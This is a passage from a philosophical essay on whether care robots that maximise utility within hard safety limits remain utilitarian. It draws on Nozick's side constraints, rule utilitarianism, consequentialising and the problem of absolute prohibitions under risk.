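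Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and check. Hatfield-Dodds's question therefore becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model from experience and build a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error in some learned models of this kind, and these measurements could help justify a value for ε, at least in situations similar to those in the data.

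Farrell and colleagues describe current practice through 11 case studies. Researchers have model-checked the decision rules of a household robot in a test house full of sensors. A triage system for emergency departments uses rules that doctors can inspect, but researchers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. Most deployed systems work only in restricted settings, and engineers still have no general way to combine proofs, simulations and physical tests into a single argument that a robot is safe. The evidence that Farrell and colleagues list for the 11 systems concerns safety requirements, decision rules and responses to faults, and none of it proves that a robot's choices are the best available.

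## Is maximising within fixed limits still utilitarian?

If the care robot's utilities measure the well-being of everyone affected, including the people in the ward, expected-utility act utilitarianism requires it to take the shortcut, worth 7. A rule against any risk of collision requires the long route, worth 4. The value of 7 already accounts for the harm of a possible collision, so that harm cannot justify the rule, and anyone who adds the rule needs another reason for it.

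A limit conflicts with utilitarianism only when it forbids a better option that is available. Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, describes every utilitarian decision as constrained maximisation, but the constraints are facts or assumptions about what other utilitarians will do, so they don't create this conflict. Nor does a battery too weak for the long route, because it restricts the robot without requiring it to do less good than it can.

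### Limits on one's own acts

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended such limits in 1974 and called them side constraints. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains the idea with a sheriff who can stop a murderous mob only by killing an innocent person. Suppose the mob would otherwise kill five people. If respect for rights is a goal, the sheriff should kill the one, because one violation is better than five. If it is a side constraint, the sheriff may not kill the innocent person. Nozick sees no dilemma, because he thinks we must not kill but have no matching duty to prevent others from killing.

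A utilitarian will ask why anyone who cares about rights would accept five violations instead of one. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022), Nozick answers that each person is an end, and nobody may use a person as a tool for other people's purposes. Adding up amounts of respect across people misses this point. In a less violent example from *Duty and Doubt*, you may not neglect your own children even if that would lead more parents to care lovingly for theirs.

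The constraint also holds when breaking it once would keep the agent from breaking it more often later. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives the example of a lie that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Someone who accepts a constraint against lying should still not tell the first lie. Designers can therefore mean three different things by "the robot must not hit people".

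| Limit | May the robot hit one person to stop another machine from hitting five? | May it hit one person to avoid hitting five itself later? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise collisions, whoever causes them | yes | yes |
| Minimise the robot's own collisions | no | yes |
| Never choose to hit anyone | no | no |

Only the last row describes a side constraint in Nozick's sense. A bound on the robot's expected number of collisions over a whole run is closer to the middle row, because it lets the robot accept one collision to avoid others.

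### Limits as the best rules

Rule utilitarians justify limits by the good that comes from following rules. Harsanyi defines a right action as one that follows the correct moral rule for the situation. The correct rule is the one that would yield the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations. This definition suits robots well because a manufacturer usually installs the same policy in every robot of a model, and so chooses a rule for all of them.

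Rules also change what people expect. *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (Harsanyi, 1977) treats this effect as the basic difference between act and rule utilitarianism. Suppose visitors stay away from the ward once they know robots rush through it, and this lowers the value of each trip by 4 units. A general policy of taking the shortcut is then worth 7 − 4 = 3, less than the 4 units for going the long way. But a single shortcut that nobody hears about is still worth 7. In that case, an act utilitarian robot would take the shortcut, while a rule utilitarian robot would still go the long way.

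In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) replies to Harsanyi that act utilitarians can create useful expectations too. In his example, Damon and Pythias agree to meet for lunch, but Damon wakes with a mild hangover and stays in bed. Regan thinks common sense excuses him. Pythias could still rely on the agreement, because going to the restaurant makes sense if Damon is about 50% likely to come, or even somewhat less. Regan admits it is puzzling how each man's expectation can justify the other's.

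The reply works less well for safety. If crossing the ward safely is worth 1 to a visitor and a collision is worth −99, the visitor should cross only if the chance of avoiding a collision is above 99%. People need much firmer assurances about being hit than about lunch. An act utilitarian *designer* can still provide them, because installing a policy is an act, and its consequences include the visitors' fear. The designer might therefore install the same limit that a rule utilitarian would.

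Neither of them has a reason to make the limit absolute. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the patient will die unless the medicine arrives quickly. If visitors would accept an exception for such emergencies, a rule with that exception does more good than one without it. Richard Brandt and David Lyons argued that rule utilitarianism is equivalent to act utilitarianism. Harsanyi rejects this because a rule with too many exceptions would give people less confidence. But on his account, the limit should be only as strict as that confidence and the other benefits of a common rule require.

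### Limits as protection against error

The philosopher R. M. Hare separated two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, we use utilitarian reasoning to select good general principles. At the intuitive level, we follow those principles in daily life without recalculating, because we are often hurried, ignorant or biased. Hooker gives some evidence of bias in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, pointing out that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country.

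Robots make errors too. Suppose a rule forbids the care robot to enter an isolation room. Entering does 50 units of good if the patient inside is in danger, which happens on one trip in 1,000, and otherwise does 10 units of harm by spreading infection. The robot's sensor detects 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of other trips. Over 100,000 trips, a robot that enters whenever the alarm sounds will do 99 × 50 = 4,950 units of good in real emergencies and 999 × 10 = 9,990 units of harm in false alarms, so it would do better never to enter.

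But a utilitarian robot whose model included these error rates would not need the rule. It would calculate that only 9% of alarms are real, which gives entering an expected utility of about −4.6, so it would stay outside. The rule helps when the robot's model is wrong in ways the robot cannot detect, for example if it assumes every alarm is real. Hare's argument therefore supports limits best where the designers have good evidence about errors they cannot correct in the model.

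A utilitarian who accepts a limit for Hare's reason should also be willing to remove it when the evidence changes. If a better sensor reduced false alarms to 0.1%, the loss from them would be only 999 units per 100,000 trips, and the robot should start to enter. Nozick's reason for a limit does not depend on how good the sensor is.

### Limits rewritten as values

Another approach, which philosophers call consequentialising, is to change the ranking of outcomes so that obeying the limit always counts as producing the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an act's outcome can include the act itself, so an outcome can be worse simply because someone breaks a promise in it.

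A penalty for each broken promise does not reproduce a side constraint. If Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, the penalty favours breaking it, because one broken promise is better than two. Consequentialisers therefore usually make the ranking of outcomes depend on the agent. Abe ranks his own broken promise as worse than Bert's and Carl's together, but a bystander need not.

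The encyclopedia also gives a general recipe, which it calls the Footian Procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot. The procedure takes any moral theory and ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. For the care robot, one would rank every policy with a collision risk of at most 0.05 above every policy with a higher risk, and rank the policies within each group by expected utility. The highest-ranked policy then solves the constrained problem. This ranking applies to whole policies, and Skalse and Abate's result implies that no single step-by-step reward can generally replace it.

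Nozick regarded this kind of move as a gimmick. One can also use it to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. James Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If he is right, we learn nothing about how a robot will behave by calling it consequentialist.

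Whether this matters depends on why one consequentialises. Seth Lazar does it only to apply decision theory to a theory based on duties, so he does not need the new ranking to explain why an act is wrong. Neither do engineers who replace a prohibition with an infinite penalty. Others want a theory that is more plausible than both utilitarianism and its rivals, so they need an independent reason for the ranking. The reason they give is that agents have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

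Christopher Howard objects that this misidentifies the source of the reason not to kill. If the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth, that reason should come from the value of your victim, not from a wish to avoid killing anyone yourself. The encyclopedia's reply is that the victim's value may itself give you a reason to prefer not to kill.

Special responsibility is harder to apply to robots. Suppose a hospital owns two, and one can stop the other from hitting five people only by hitting one person itself. Under a ranking that depends on which robot is acting, the first robot should let the five collisions happen. But the hospital is responsible for both robots, so it can't justify this by calling the second robot's collisions someone else's responsibility. It would need a reason like Nozick's, about how one may treat the person who would be hit.

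Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that certain moral views have no consequentialist equivalent. According to the encyclopedia, one of Brown's examples is a dilemma in which every available act is wrong. An ordinary ranking of finitely many outcomes always permits at least one act. A circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, could permit none, but Brown disputes that a consequentialist can use one.

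Even when consequentialising succeeds, the result need not be utilitarian. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, which is the same from everyone's point of view. A ranking that puts a policy worth 7 below one worth 4 because of a rule does not measure total well-being.

### Absolute limits under risk

So far the agent has known whether an act breaks the limit. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what an absolute prohibition requires when the agent does not know. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory tells you to stop deliberate attackers but never to kill an innocent person. You don't know whether either skier is aware of the danger.

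Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible policies for such a theory:

- **Forbid any chance of a violation.** Almost every act then becomes wrong. Any act might break a promise that you have forgotten, and even the care robot's long way has zero risk only because the model leaves out unlikely accidents.
- **Forbid only certain violations.** The prohibition then almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
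- **Forbid risks above a threshold.** Acts that are permissible separately may then be forbidden together.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the care robot can make two independent trips, each with a collision risk of 0.04. Judged separately, each trip is permissible whether or not the robot makes the other. But the probability of at least one collision on the two trips is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, so making both is forbidden. A stricter standard for single trips only postpones the problem, because small risks add up over many trips, as they did when the shield allowed ten shortcuts in a row.

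It sometimes makes sense for two permissible acts to be wrong together. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal expert may cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets off the bomb. Cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other, but the robot's two trips do not affect each other in this way.

One reply is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole sequence. After a first trip with a risk of 0.04, the robot may make a second only if that trip's risk is at most 1 − 0.95/0.96, or about 0.01. Huemer objects that a court system would soon use up any budget. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. If each juror had a separate budget instead, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger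 evidence in the next trial than a new juror would.

Similarly, a new robot could take a shortcut that an older robot of the same model had to avoid. A regulator can accept this and set a yearly budget for each robot as a practical way to control the number of accidents. Someone who thinks that injuring an innocent person is always wrong would find it harder to accept, since whether an act is wrong should not depend on the period the budget covers.

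Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. If the robot's trips go through different wards, nobody faces a risk above 0.04 and both trips are permissible. The problem returns if the same patient is at risk on both trips. Suppose, too, that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of a wrongful death. Huemer also gives an example in which a soldier can end a just war in three ways, any of which would save many more lives than it took.

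| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb 500 people, with a 10% chance that all are innocent | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The limit forbids only the first tactic, although that tactic is clearly the least bad. Limits on individual risk therefore need to be combined with a separate limit on total harm.

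Tarsney replies that each choice should be judged by itself. On this view, both trips are permissible, and their joint risk of 0.0784 is irrelevant because the pair is not a single choice. Tarsney admits that this has a strange result for the skiers. If one bullet could hit both, you might be allowed to fire it only if you could also have shot them separately.

Tarsney also tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose you are unsure whether you promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and you would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

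| | You promised | You did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

If the probability of a promise is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. This is called stochastic dominance, and Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. At 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates and the argument doesn't apply.

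A threshold of 0.5 is far too high for a care robot, or for a judge who might punish an innocent person. Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard of caution and allows stricter principles. But the argument from dominance cannot justify a threshold of 0.05 in a simple case like this one.

Tarsney also gives a general argument against absolute limits. Suppose you may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It seems you may then take such a risk 1,000 times, with different people each time, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. It should not matter whether you take all the risks at once by pressing a single button, whether you know that exactly ten innocent people will die, or even whether you know their names. So you may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolute prohibition forbids. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject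 the step from 1,000 choices to one.

Huemer proposes giving the prohibition a large but finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. A trip with a risk of 0.04 is then permissible if its benefit exceeds 0.04W, and two independent trips that each pass this test also pass it together. W can be much larger than the loss of well-being in a collision, so this view need not be utilitarian. But a large enough benefit can justify even a collision that is sure to happen, so the limit is no longer absolute. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what is distinctive about a morality of duties.

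### Does a machine that maximises a reward act rightly?

Many designs, such as Makarova and Abbas's home-care robot, maximise mission success rather than well-being, so they would not be utilitarian even without a constraint.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when we can describe a reward-maximising agent's behaviour as moral. They argue that the agent needs a reward function that represents morality, separate from any reward for its task. On their account, behaviour is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward. Success at the task doesn't make the behaviour right, just as profit doesn't make an act right.

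Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a system trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The system learned one policy from the game's points and another from demonstrations of good behaviour, then switched between them. But the rewards it inferred from the demonstrations mixed points for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts. They conclude that neither set of rewards represents morality, so there is no principled basis for calling any of the system's behaviour moral.

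They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed order. One of these values is the agent's own achievement. If achievement ranked last, the agent would choose the moral policy that was best for its task. But the design allows achievement to rank above some moral values, so the agent may put its task ahead of them. Knoks and Slavkovik also object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

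Their test is difficult for utilitarian machines with hard limits to pass. If the moral reward is total well-being, a limit that lowers total well-being makes the robot choose a morally worse policy. If the limit is itself a moral requirement, the moral reward has to include it. For some limits on total risk this is impossible, as the example of the two wards with optional shortcuts showed. It seems better to let a formula define part of what is morally right than to conclude that such a robot cannot act morally.

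The test also cannot show whether the moral reward is correct. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent gets 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical, so its best policy is to ask first and then do as it is told. If the answer is "kill", killing passes the test as right, because it maximises the supposedly ethical reward. Knoks and Slavkovik call this moral theory very odd, and they do not treat their criterion as decisive.

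They also want a machine to give reasons for its choices, and find "it maximized the reward" uninformative. A care robot with a separate safety limit could at least report that it rejected the shortcut because the risk of a collision was 0.1. For an act utilitarian, however, a good explanation does not make the robot's choice right, and is valuable only for its effects, such as helping people to trust the robot or correct its mistakes.
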